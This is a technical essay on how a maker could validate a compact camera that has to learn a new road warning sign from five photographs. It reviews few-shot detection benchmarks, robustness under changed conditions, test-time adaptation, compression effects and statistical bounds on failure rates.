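Increasing the examples from five to 30 barely improved results on the rare classes, while GLIP did better on them with no examples. Even the competition winner scored only 20.2 on rare classes and 64.3 on common ones. Madan and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data contains few pictures of strollers compared with trucks. It would contain none of a sign that didn't exist yet, so our new sign could be harder than any class in the benchmark.

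The choice of examples matters most when there are few of them. Madan and colleagues drew three random sets of examples and, for each class, kept the set that did best on separate validation images. This raised AP by 1.7 points with five examples per class and by 0.1 with 30. With five examples, AP for strollers rose from 13.1 to 18.5. The better pictures showed large strollers with little in front of them, while many strollers in the random set were small, blurred or partly hidden. A maker with only five photographs of a sign can't choose among sets this way, but it can ask for better photographs.

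Unlabelled objects in the support photographs can also interfere with training. Ordinary fine-tuning treats everything without a label as background, so it penalises the detector for finding a car in a picture where someone labelled only the motorcycle. One detector improved from 16.1 to 17.2 AP with a loss that allows for missing labels. For the camera, someone should label every sign in the five photographs, including the old ones.

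The strongest detectors are too large for a low-power camera chip. The winning team kept its method private, but both runners-up used Swin-L, a transformer backbone with about 197 million parameters. At 32 bits each, the parameters take up about 790 megabytes, more than 400 times as much as the MCUNet network in the TinyTrain experiments. The smallest backbone in the comparison, ResNet-50, has about 25 million parameters. The detector that used it reached only 3.9 AP with ten examples per class, and 0.5 on rare classes. That detector was also pretrained on much less data, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to size.

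A maker can still run a large network on a server to find more pictures of the new sign. Shoeb and colleagues describe a system that flags unknown objects in fleet recordings and lets an engineer search the flagged objects with a text query or a sample picture. They trained the flagging component on ordinary street scenes and tested it on two collections of street obstacles, with 16 kinds of object that were absent from the training data. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 80.2% on one collection and 54.4% on the other. A network six times as large scored 77.3% and 58.3%, so size alone didn't make flagging reliable. A new warning sign may be harder to flag than an obstacle because it looks so much like the triangles in the training data.

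### What the detection challenges measured

Two recent competitions tested detectors on images unlike those in pretraining. *NTIRE 2025 Challenge on Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection* (Qiu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used pictures of fruit, car parks seen from the air, and damaged cars. *The Second Challenge on Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection at NTIRE 2026* (Qiu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fruit with underwater scenes. Both tested perception components, but neither included the view from a moving car.

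Teams received one, five or ten labelled objects per class. In the open track they could use any pretrained model, while in the closed track they could use only MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, as source data. The final score was the average AP with five examples, plus the average with ten, plus twice the average with one, for a maximum of 400. The open-track winners scored 231.0 in 2025 and 217.2 in 2026, but these totals are hard to compare because the images changed. The table gives the winners' AP with one, five and ten examples on the two collections that both competitions used.

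| Winner | Car parks | Car damage |
|---|---|---|
| Open track, 2025 | 60.4 / 58.9 / 59.0 | 48.8 / 49.3 / 48.0 |
| Open track, 2026 | 59.2 / 59.2 / 59.2 | 45.2 / 46.2 / 48.8 |
| Closed track, 2025 | 23.0 / 29.7 / 28.0 | 20.1 / 29.7 / 33.0 |
| Closed track, 2026 | 41.5 / 46.7 / 51.9 | 21.8 / 34.8 / 36.3 |

The 2026 open-track winner scored the same on car parks, to two decimal places, regardless of how many examples it had, presumably because its detector could already recognize cars. A high five-shot score in the open track is therefore poor evidence that a detector can learn something unfamiliar from five pictures. Extra examples had a clearer effect in the closed track, where going from one to five raised the 2026 winner's score on car damage by 13 points. Large models played a part there too, because that team generated extra training images from text and used a vision-language model to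 label them.

The 2026 open winner started from a detector that finds objects from text descriptions. The team cropped the labelled objects, altered the crops, pasted them elsewhere in the images and fine-tuned the detector on the result. The team found that most remaining errors were wrong classes rather than missed objects, so it added Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, as a second classifier. Warning signs probably cause the same kind of error, since the triangle is easy to find and the pictogram is hard to read. But even the smallest version of Qwen3-VL has about two billion parameters, too many for our camera. The team also flipped crops, which would turn a sign for a left bend into one for a right bend.

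The winning team of 2025 used more modest hardware, fine-tuning its detector, Grounding DINO, on a single data-centre graphics card, according to Qiu and colleagues. A manufacturer could easily do this at headquarters, but it doesn't make the finished detector any smaller.

### Reading signs from another country

Signs for the same hazard differ between countries, so using a classifier outside the country it was trained in creates a kind of distribution shift. *Cross-domain Few-shot In-context Learning for Enhancing Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) proposes using official template drawings instead of a large set of training photographs. A detector finds the sign in the road scene and crops it. The system then identifies the sign using text descriptions generated from the templates. Because the template examples go into the model's input, adding a country requires no retraining on its signs.

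*Cross-domain Multi-step Thinking* (2024) addresses the same task without labelled photographs. It identifies the difference between clean templates and real signs as a central difficulty, and notes that existing methods perform worst when signs differ between countries. Both papers concern a perception component.

The approach suits a new sign because the official drawing is available before the first plate is made, but a description helps only if it mentions what distinguishes the sign. "A red triangle with a black animal" fits both deer and cattle signs. TinyTrain scored 79.3% on German signs with a far smaller network, but its support and query images came from the same country.

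### Changing one condition at a time

Most driving tests combine many conditions in one average. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, separated them in a test of whole driving policies. They used VISTA, a simulator that builds scenes from recorded drives, and described each environment by five factors:

- scene: rural or urban
- time: day or night
- season: spring, summer, autumn or winter
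- weather: dry, rain or snow
- agents: the other road users, such as cars or animals

If a policy trained in environment $e$ and the test takes place in $e'$, the number of changed factors is:

$$k=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\mathbf{1}[e_i\neq e'_i]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if factor $i$ differs and 0 otherwise. All test environments with the same $k$ form a shell. For a policy trained on a rural road on a dry summer day with cars, the same road at night is in shell 1, and a city street at night is in shell 2.

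Each run lasts up to 200 simulator steps, or just under seven seconds, and succeeds if no collision or other event ends it early. The table shows success rates for policies trained in that rural summer environment. The first two were trained from scratch, while the others use a small transformer on top of a large frozen network.

| Policy | One change | Two changes | Three changes | Time per image |
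|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% | about 7 ms |
| Transformer | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 17 ms |
| Transformer on DINO | 86.2% | 81.9% | 85.3% | about 40 ms |
| Transformer on CLIP | 86.9% | 84.8% | 89.2% | about 67 ms |
| Transformer on BLIP-2 | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% | 2,355 ms |

The large pretrained networks helped the most, but they also took longer. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 65 metres in the time BLIP-2 needs to process one image. The study used a cluster of A100 data-centre processors, so a chip in the car would probably take even longer. Giving the transformer 16 frames instead of one lowered its average over all changed environments from 57.2% to 49.2%.

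When only one factor changed, success fell by an average of 31.2% from rural to urban scenes, 31.0% from day to night, 10.3% when animals replaced cars, and 6.9% in rain. In a city at night, it fell by 28.6%, compared with about 62% if the losses from scene and time had added up. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may restore some of the edges that help a policy steer. Moving from a spring day to a summer night, however, lowered success by 81.0%.

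These comparisons are less controlled than they look. A drop from spring to summer can only be measured with a policy trained in spring, which is a different model from the one behind the summer results. The scenes also come from different recordings. With BLIP-2, the success rate was 60.6% in the city on a dry summer day, 80.7% in rain and 84.8% at night. Rain and darkness are unlikely to make driving easier, so the dry daytime recordings may show harder roads.

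The shell averages also cover different numbers of environments. For the BLIP-2 policy trained in one environment, the paper lists five environments with one change, seven with two changes and three with three changes. The rise from 87.6% with two changes to 89.8% with three may therefore come from which environments are in each shell. The average over all 15 environments is 88.5%, but the policy scored only 60.6% in the daytime city.

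The abstract reports a gain of 11.8 points from increasing the training data from five recorded drives to 14, but the five drives were from spring and the 14 from summer, so the gain can't be attributed to the number of drives alone. Within summer, the gain was 4.8 points, from 52.4% to 57.2%. A policy trained on a single autumn drive reached 51.5%, compared with 45.4% for five spring drives, so the content of the drives can matter as much as their number.

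A policy trained in winter snow succeeded 98.0% of the time with one factor changed, compared with 65.5% for a policy trained on the same number of summer drives. But only one of the 16 environments the paper lists differs from the winter training environment in a single factor. It has animals in place of cars, which is one of the mildest changes. With three factors changed, success fell to 40.5% for the winter policy and 36.3% for the summer policy.

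There is clearer evidence that more varied training helps. When Mallak and Maalouf added summer nights to the BLIP-2 policy's rural training data, its success rate in the daytime city rose from 60.6% to 70.1%. On the original rural road, it fell only from 100% to 98.3%.

For our camera, the method is more useful than the percentages, because rain may hardly affect a policy that steers by the edges of the road yet make a distant pictogram unreadable. A tester can still arrange the camera's test cells in the same way, by how many conditions differ from those in the support photographs.

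### Adapting while driving

In test-time adaptation, a model adjusts itself on the unlabelled images that arrive while it is in use. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, tried this on end-to-end models, which plan a path from sensor data, so these are also tests of whole policies. The method minimises a loss that needs no labels:

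$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}H(q_i)+\lambda\lVert \hat p-p\rVert^2$$

$$H(q)=-q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

Here $q_i$ is the model's probability for one of $N$ perception outputs, for example that an object is a pedestrian. The entropy $H$ is highest at 50%, so reducing it makes the model's outputs more certain. The other term uses the car's own movement. The method recomputes the car's predicted current position ($\hat p$) from the previous frame and compares it with the observed position ($p$). The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms.

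The method changes only the scale and offset values in selected normalisation layers, on average about 0.01% of a model's parameters. The paper's text gives 0.11%, but its parameter counts come to about a tenth of that. The method keeps each value close to a running average of its recent values. If the change doesn't improve the prediction of the car's position, the method restores the old values.

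Fang and colleagues measure the share of lost performance that adaptation recovers. UniAD, one of the six models they tested on recorded drives, had an average path error of 0.94 metres on clean images and 1.38 on images with strong artificial noise. Adaptation lowered the error to 1.25, so the recovery was:

$$\frac{1.38-1.25}{1.38-0.94}\approx 30\%$$

Its collision rate rose from 0.29% to 0.95% with noise and fell to 0.72% with adaptation, still about two and a half times the clean rate. The average recovery in path error across all six models was 36.4%. One model recovered 94.8%, but noise had raised its error by only about two centimetres. Without that model, the average is 24.7%.

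Adaptation also removed 57.6% of the path error caused by fog, 26.0% of that caused by snow and 24.7% of that caused by changes in brightness. Software had added these effects to clean images, and the evidence from Taori and colleagues gives little reason to expect the same gains in real weather. Another test, without artificial changes, took a model trained in Boston and tested it in three districts of Singapore. In the best case, adaptation reduced the path error from 1.06 to 0.90 metres and the collision rate from 0.45% to 0.25%. In the worst case, the path error fell from 1.32 to 1.25 metres and the collision rate from 0.51% to 0.47%. In Boston, the model had a path error of 0.61 metres and a collision rate of 0.01%.

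The method depends on accurate estimates of the car's position and heading. When Fang and colleagues combined motion blur with position errors of about four metres and heading errors of about ten degrees, UniAD's path error didn't improve. Under ordinary image noise, results got worse in some scenarios even though the average improved.

In most of these tests, the model planned a path but didn't control the car. Fang and colleagues also let five models drive ten simulated routes with noisy images. After adaptation, all five had higher overall driving scores, but two had collisions on as many routes as before. The largest reduction was from seven routes with collisions to four. Where the researchers had tried several configurations, they reported the one with the highest driving score after adaptation, so part of the gain may be luck.

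On data-centre processors, adaptation took an average of 20 milliseconds per frame. The models had between 11 and 132 million parameters, and the largest, UniAD, took 47 milliseconds. Fang and colleagues do not settle when a system should start or pause adapting, a decision that would require monitoring the inputs.

Lowering entropy could make the camera's classifications worse. Suppose it classifies a wet new sign as a deer with 60% probability. Raising that to 90% cuts the entropy from 0.67 to 0.33, so the method would favour the change even though the classification is wrong. The car's movement wouldn't reveal the error, because a car usually takes the same path past either sign. Changing the normalisation layers would also leave the stored prototypes out of date, as any tuning of the backbone does.

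### How close these tests come to five photographs

In *FSDAM*, Hamid, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict where a driver looks, using 90 labelled examples from eight kinds of driving scenario. The study tests neither road-object perception nor a driving policy, but its design is useful for our question. The researchers froze a seven-billion-parameter backbone and trained 13.6 million additional parameters. They then tested the model on three other driving datasets without further tuning, which is closer to our case than drawing the support and test images from the same dataset. They also retrained two competing models on the same 90 examples, so that no model had the advantage of more training data. The table compares this design with the other studies that have driving or cross-domain results.

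| Study | Tests | Labelled data for the task | Difference between those data and the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madan and colleagues | Detector | 5 to 30 objects per class | None by design |
| Qiu and colleagues, 2025 and 2026 | Detector | 1 to 10 objects per class | None by design |
| Mallak and Maalouf | Driving policy | 1 to 14 recorded drives | Up to three factors |
| Fang and colleagues | Driving policy | Full training sets | Artificial changes or another city |
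| Hamid and colleagues | Gaze prediction | 90 images | Other datasets |

None of the detection benchmarks or policy studies measures how well a network small enough for a camera chip learns a new road sign from five photographs and then recognizes it under several changed conditions at once. The detection benchmarks provide about as few labels as our camera has, but they test models under the same conditions they learned in. The policy studies do change the conditions, but none of their models has to learn a new class.

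The earlier test plan has 144 combinations of light, weather, camera and region, and the five photographs cover one of them. Ten combinations differ from that one in one factor, 37 in two, 60 in three and 36 in all four, so two thirds of the camera's test involves at least three changes at once. A maker can measure performance on these combinations by using old signs as stand-ins. It would train its small network and a larger one on five and on 30 daylight photographs of each sign, then report the scores separately for each number of changes. Comparing those scores would show whether more photographs, a larger network or images from other conditions would help most.

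## Testing the compressed model on its own hardware

A network often has to shrink to fit on the camera's chip. Quantisation stores its numbers with fewer bits, and pruning sets some of its weights to zero.

Suppose the last layer computes a score from three features with weights 0.64, −0.36 and 0.13. A positive score means the new sign and a negative score means a deer sign. To quantise the weights to 4 bits, the software might use a step of 0.1 and store each weight as the nearest whole number of steps, here 6, −4 and 1. Pruning one weight would instead remove 0.13, the smallest in magnitude. The new sign has feature values (2, 1, 1) in daylight, and darkness lowers the first to 0.4.

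| Version | Weights | Score by day | Score at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.64, −0.36, 0.13 | 1.05 | 0.026 |
| Quantised | 0.6, −0.4, 0.1 | 0.90 | −0.06 |
| Pruned | 0.64, −0.36, 0 | 0.92 | −0.104 |

All three versions recognise the sign by day, but only the original does at night. Compression slightly changes every score, which can change the classification only for images near the class boundary. Darkness moved this image close to the boundary, so a daylight test wouldn't have shown the problem.

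Engineers often ship a different network from the one they evaluated. Somvanshi and colleagues describe a common workflow in which machine-learning specialists train and validate a network, often ignoring the chip's limits, and only then prune and quantise it. Many microcontrollers have no hardware for floating-point arithmetic, so they can't run the original network efficiently.

A compressed model running on its own hardware can be about as accurate as the original. In the O-FSCIL experiments, Wibowo and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 62.37% for the 32-bit network on a graphics card and 62.44% for the 8-bit version on a microcontroller. However, they trained the network further after quantising it, and they didn't test either version under distribution shift.

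### Pruned networks under shift

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet for each level of pruning. Removing half the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but accuracy on 170 of the 1,000 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. Removing 90% of the weights lowered average accuracy to 72.6% and raised the number of such classes to 637. At the 5% significance level used, chance alone would produce about 50.

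Quantisation to 8-bit integers did less damage, with an accuracy of 76.5% and 119 affected classes. Hooker and colleagues also counted how many of 50,000 test images had a different most common prediction in the compressed and uncompressed networks. They found 5,136 at 90% pruning and 2,093 with 8-bit integers. They also found 2,019 with 16-bit numbers, which should have very little effect, so most of the 8-bit count may come from differences between training runs.

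Human reviewers judged that 44% of a sample of images affected by pruning required distinguishing closely related classes, compared with 9% of other images. Warning signs that differ only in their pictograms pose the same difficulty.

Removing 90% of the networks' weights reduced accuracy more on artificially corrupted images than on clean ones. In relative terms, the pruned networks were about 5% less accurate than the full ones on clean images, 8% less accurate with altered brightness, and 40% less accurate with one type of noise.

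*Lost in Pruning* (Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues, 2021) measured what share of a network's weights could be removed before its error rate rose by more than half a percentage point. For VGG16, a large convolutional network, that share was 98.0% on familiar images and 80.9% on average on corrupted ones. For a wide ResNet, it fell only from 98.0% to 95.7%. For a small ResNet, it was almost zero under some types of noise.

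Those figures are for removing individual weights. Removing whole filters (the groups of weights that each produce one channel) speeds up a chip more and so suits a camera better, but networks pruned this way made more errors on corrupted images. Training on some corruptions restored much of the lost robustness, though the test corruptions were of the same general kinds as those used in training. Liebenwein and colleagues advise against pruning at all if unexpected shifts may occur in use.

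Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, reached a more favourable result. They compared six compression methods on five networks, removing between 50% and 95% of the weights and training each combination five times. The test images were small photographs with 15 kinds of corruption. The methods fell into three groups:

- Traditional methods prune during or after ordinary training. They made the networks less robust, especially when they removed many weights.
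- Rewinding methods prune a trained network, then restart its learning-rate schedule and train again, in some cases from early weights. They moderately improved both accuracy and robustness.
- Initialisation methods never train the weights. They start from random ones and use the training images to decide which to remove. They improved robustness the most, sometimes with slightly lower accuracy on clean images.

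Diffenderfer and colleagues blame unsuitable compression methods for the earlier losses. That explanation fits the results of Hooker and colleagues, who used one of the traditional methods, but it doesn't fully explain those of Liebenwein and colleagues, who restarted the learning-rate schedule after each round of pruning, much as rewinding methods do. The studies also measured different things. A network can gain accuracy on average over 15 corruptions and still lose accuracy on one of them, and Liebenwein and colleagues looked for the point at which a loss appears.

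The initialisation methods did best at high levels of pruning when the original network was much larger than its task required. A camera backbone with half a million parameters has little capacity to spare, so its maker shouldn't count on similar results.

### Recent results on quantised vision models

In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) applied 16 quantisation methods to ten CLIP-type networks. They simulated the quantisation by rounding the numbers but still calculating in floating point. For the robustness results, they kept only 8-bit versions that lost less than 2% of their accuracy on ordinary images. Robustness to artificial noise, blur and weather improved by 8.9% on average, while accuracy on natural shifts, such as sketches and unusual photographs, fell slightly.

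Quantised models also relied more on misleading backgrounds. The relative loss of accuracy on animals in unusual surroundings grew by 2.6 percentage points with a simple 8-bit method and by 12.5 points with 4-bit weights. A method that rotates the features before rounding them avoided the increase at 8 bits, but not at 4.

Bouguerra and colleagues attribute both results to rounding errors, which mask weak features, including fine detail and some noise, so the network relies more on coarse features. For our camera, the coarse feature is a warning sign's triangle and the fine detail is its pictogram. Greater robustness to noise would be little use if the camera could no longer recognize the pictograms that distinguish one warning sign from another.

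In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) quantised only the weights, to 4 bits. DeiT-S, a small transformer, lost 0.9 percentage points of accuracy on clean ImageNet images, 5.6 on images with severely altered contrast, and about 4 on images with noise. The loss with noise seems to contradict the improvement that Bouguerra and colleagues found, but they used more bits, milder corruption and a test with ten classes instead of 1,000. At 3 bits, DeiT-S still had 73.6% accuracy on clean images, down from 79.9% at full precision, but its average accuracy over the contrast test and three types of noise fell from 34.0% to 12.1%.

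ResNet-50, a convolutional network, lost only 0.15 points on the one corruption reported for it. However, its size fell from 97.8 to 91.0 megabytes, whereas storing every weight in 4 bits would have reduced it to about an eighth of its original size. Most of its weights must have kept their full precision, so this result doesn't show that convolutional networks are safe to quantise.

Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues tried to repair the damage by training a small correction to the last layer on clean images. For DeiT-S, the correction recovered 2.7 of the 5.6 points lost with altered contrast, but at most 0.4 of the roughly 4 points lost with each type of noise.

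### Comparing both versions on the same images

The camera's maker has to repeat the tests with the compressed network, starting with the prototypes. Suppose compression lowers the first feature of every image by 0.4. In the earlier example, the boundary between the deer sign and the new sign was at 2. If the maker recomputes the prototypes with the compressed backbone, the boundary moves to 1.6 and no reading changes. If the maker keeps the old prototypes, the boundary stays at 2, and the camera will misread every new sign whose first feature was between 2 and 2.4 before compression.

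The constant that converts distances into confidence also needs refitting on validation images. In experiments by Bouguerra and colleagues, quantised models had an average calibration error of 1.1% after a similar adjustment. The original models had an average error of 6.9%, but they had not been adjusted.

The tester then runs both versions on identical images in every shift cell and records which answers change. Suppose the test has 10,000 images and both versions score 95%:

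| | Compressed version right | Compressed version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Full version right** | 9,350 | 150 |
| **Full version wrong** | 150 | 350 |

McNemar's test, a standard paired test, uses only the 300 images on which one version is right and the other wrong. If compression has no effect on overall accuracy, each of these is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. A split of 150 to 150 is as even as possible, so the p-value is 1. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy has a half-width of:

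$$1.96\times\frac{\sqrt{150+150}}{10{,}000}\approx 0.34\%$$

Testing the two versions on separate sets of 10,000 images would give about 0.60%. The paired test is therefore good evidence that overall accuracy has hardly changed, if the images are independent and have the right mix of signs and conditions.

Similar overall accuracy doesn't show that the two versions behave alike. Of the compressed version's 500 errors, 150 are new, so an engineer who had studied every error of the full version would have missed 30% of them. The new errors may also be concentrated in one class. Suppose 400 of the images show the new sign and the full version reads 380 of them correctly. If the compressed version misreads 60 of those 380 and corrects none of the other 20, recall on the new sign falls from 95% to 80%, while overall accuracy stays the same. A paired test on those 400 images alone would detect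 this easily, because all 60 changes are from right to wrong.

A single cell has too few images for this comparison. Even if every change is for the worse, the results for at least six images must change for McNemar's test to reach the 5% significance level. In a cell of 30 images, the compressed model could get five more wrong, a drop of 17 percentage points in accuracy, without reaching that level, so the tester has to pool related cells.

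The table also leaves out images that both versions get wrong in different ways. Some wrong answers are more dangerous than others, so these images need to be counted too.

Compressing a language model often turns some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, and these changes can cancel out in its accuracy. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) calls them "flips" and reports them even where accuracy was similar. In *Chinese Decision* (2026), 8-bit quantisation changed accuracy by at most 0.018 points over 307,900 decisions, while between 948 and 1,240 decisions changed in each direction. In an extreme case with 198 questions, reported in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), both versions of the model answered 43% correctly, but 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

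Some answers may change even without compression, so the tester should also run the full version twice. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) does this with different batch sizes and a different order of test items, to measure how many decisions change between runs. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), switching software changed 0.25% to 0.33% of one language model's decisions, while two 8-bit formats changed 0.88% and 2.12%. But in a smaller check in *Chinese Decision*, switching software and switching to 8 bits each changed 0.83%. A maker therefore needs to measure these changes on its own network.

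The maker can find changed answers without labels by running the original and compressed models on unlabelled fleet recordings. People then label only the images on which the two models disagree. This can uncover rare failures with little labelling, but it misses errors that both models share.

### Failures that only the device shows

A compressed network can pass all these tests on a desktop computer and still fail in the car. One reason is that the images may differ. A camera's processor turns raw sensor readings into a picture by adjusting colour and brightness, reducing noise and resizing. If the test images went through other software, the network in the car receives different pixels for the same scene. In an extreme case, swapped red and blue channels would give our warning sign a blue border. To check for such differences, the maker can run recorded sensor readings through the car's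 own software and compare the resulting features with those from the desktop. The five support photographs should go through the same processing.

Timing also differs, because a desktop test waits for the network to finish each image but a car keeps moving. Suppose the camera takes 30 frames a second and the pictogram is legible at night only from 30 to 20 metres away. At 100 km/h, the car covers those 10 metres in 0.36 seconds, or about 11 frames. A network that takes 25 milliseconds per frame can keep up. If other software slows it to 50 milliseconds, it can process only about seven of them, and a longer delay could make it miss the sign. The maker should therefore test with all the car's software running and the chip at its highest permitted temperature, and count missed signs as well as wrong readings.

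Quantisation doesn't always make a network faster. In *LoopQ*, Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin (2026) tested quantised robot policies, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. They timed quantised versions of two policies on the H100, a data-centre processor, and none was faster than the 16-bit original. With 8-bit arithmetic on another processor, the L4, they were 4% to 14% faster, but the same 4-bit files ran up to 1.9 times slower on a Jetson AGX Thor, a computer for robots.

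The chip can change a network's output too. Floating-point arithmetic rounds after each step, so the order of additions matters. In 16-bit floating point, 2,048 + 1 rounds to 2,048, so adding 1 twice still gives 2,048, but adding the two ones first gives 2,050. Chips that split up the work differently can therefore produce slightly different features from the same network. Sums of whole numbers don't have this problem unless they overflow, but chips can still differ in how they round when they scale the results.

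Bukhari and colleagues ran identical files on all three processors, and the robot's success or failure matched in 90% to 99% of attempts. A classifier's results may match more often, because small differences can accumulate over a robot's many movements. With one quantisation method, a single frame produced a number too large for the 16-bit format, which crashed the program. The average errors had not indicated this risk. The policy had succeeded in 97.7% of the attempts before the crash, but counting the remaining attempts as failures reduced this to 84.4%.

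Their results also support testing compressed models under shift. Several compressed models showed no significant loss on the standard tasks but succeeded 1.5 to 4.3 percentage points less often than their originals when the researchers changed conditions such as lighting, camera position and sensor noise. These were simulated robot tasks rather than road scenes, but each compressed model attempted the same altered tasks as its original.

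If the maker uses different chips across its range, it should run the final test on each chip and repeat it when the software that translates the network for that chip changes. It may also need a separate prototype of the new sign for each chip, because a prototype computed on one chip works on another only if both produce nearly the same features for the same image.

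## Turning test results into guarantees

A test score describes only the tested images, so a guarantee about other images needs an assumption that connects them to the tested ones. Most of the formulas below are short, and the hard part is deciding whether their assumptions hold on the road.

### Bounds on the failure rate

Suppose the camera misreads the new sign with an unknown probability $p$, and the tester shows it $n$ independent images from the conditions of use. It gets through them without an error with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

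$$p_U=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If the camera makes $k$ errors, the bound is the $p$ that solves:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=0.05$$

| Independent images | Bound with no errors | Bound with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |
| 29,956 | 0.010% | 0.016% |

Five correct readings are compatible with a camera that misreads the sign almost half the time. Our five photographs provide even less evidence, because the camera has learned from them. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 images without an error.

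A camera that meets the limit can still fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of reading all 29,956 images correctly. The tester can't then add images until the result looks better, because, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains, extending the test would raise the risk of accepting an unsafe system above the stated level. To allow one error, the tester has to plan for it in advance and use about 47,400 images.

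The same paper gives ISO 21448's version of the formula for test drives. If the highest acceptable rate of hazardous behaviour is $A$ per kilometre and the risk of wrongly passing is set at 5%, the vehicle must drive $-\ln(0.05)/A$ kilometres without an incident. For an acceptable rate of one incident per million kilometres, that is about three million kilometres.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, count each decision by a classifier as one trial and keep the conditions and software version fixed. Even then, they call independence an approximation at best, because successive decisions affect each other. If our camera is driven past 200 plates and records 30 frames of each, treating the 6,000 frames as independent gives a bound of 0.05%. If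 all frames of a plate succeed or fail together, there are only 200 independent trials and the bound is 1.5%.

The maker can also invalidate the bound by choosing conditions after seeing the results. Suppose the camera fails 10% of the time in each of the 144 test cells, and the maker keeps only the cells with 30 correct readings out of 30. About six cells will pass by luck, and the maker would wrongly claim a failure rate below 10% in each. The maker can avoid this problem by deciding beforehand to release the camera only if all 144 cells pass.

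The records must also include the type of each error. Suppose the earlier fleet passed 10,000 warning signs, 100 of them new, and its log lists ten errors without further detail. The overall error rate is 0.1%, but if all ten errors were missed new signs, the camera missed 10% of the new signs. Salako and Muhammad studied logs that don't distinguish missed events from false alarms, and found that even cautious use of such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

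The maker can get a stronger result for the old signs by keeping the backbone frozen and running the archive check described earlier. If none of 29,956 independent images of old signs is reclassified as the new sign, then with 95% confidence the update has raised the failure rate on old signs by less than 1 in 10,000. The check can use existing photographs, provided there are enough from the conditions of use.

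### When the mix of conditions changes

A failure rate is an average over conditions. If condition $c$ accounts for a share $w_c$ of the signs the camera passes and has failure rate $p_c$, then:

$$p=\sum_c w_c\,p_c$$

Suppose the camera misreads 0.1% of new signs in clear weather and 5% in fog. If 1% of encounters are in fog, it misreads 0.15% of new signs overall. If 20% are in fog, it misreads 1.08%, about seven times as many, even though its error rate in each condition is the same.

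A test on 3,000 clear images and 60 fog images, all read correctly, gives a pooled bound of 0.10%, but only for a road with 2% fog. The maker can instead bound each condition separately and weight the bounds by how common fog is in each market. For 95% confidence in both bounds at once, it can use 97.5% for each, which gives 0.12% in clear weather and 6.0% in fog. The combined bound is then 0.18% with 1% fog and 1.29% with 20%. The separate bounds still assume that fog in the new market is like fog in the test, because thicker fog would also change $p_c$.

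Testers can learn only a limited amount about risk by choosing difficult scenarios. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) points out that covering every type of scenario doesn't reveal how much risk remains, because that depends on how often each scenario occurs. An operational design domain (ODD) lists the permitted conditions but not their frequencies. If testers know how often each type of scenario occurs, and how often the different scenarios within each type occur, they can estimate the remaining risk from scenario tests.

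They also argue that neither approach always improves safety more. Difficult scenarios may reveal more faults than ordinary driving, but some of those faults might cause a failure only once in thousands of years. Ordinary driving tends to reveal the faults that occur often. For the camera, this is a reason to record how often the fleet encounters each combination of light, weather and region. The fleet can do this with old signs before the new one exists.

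### How many miles would be enough

The best-known use of the zero-failure formula concerns whole vehicles. In *Driving to Safety* (RAND, 2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, Americans had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

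Proving an improvement takes much longer. If the cars' fatality rate is really 20% lower than that of human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet. Injuries are more common, so detecting a 20% lower injury rate takes 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about fatalities and injuries before release, and recommend other test methods, pilot studies and rules that can change with the technology.

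One objection is that a fleet of 100 cars is far too small. Derek Jones calculated on a mailing list that 100,000 cars driven for an hour on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation at all. Regulators can see afterwards that most airliners have been safe, but they have to approve a new type before it has such a record. He also noted that the calculation assumes that neither the vehicle nor its use changes, which is normally false, but he considers it useful for exposing claims that would be too optimistic even under ideal conditions.

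Waymo reports over 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Compared with its human benchmarks, it reports 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a 20% improvement in injuries would take 161 million miles, so Waymo's distance is more than enough to show a difference this large. However, the evidence comes from cars already in service, which Quartz (2026) notes drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. The figures also describe whole vehicles, so we can't use them to infer how often a camera misreads a sign.

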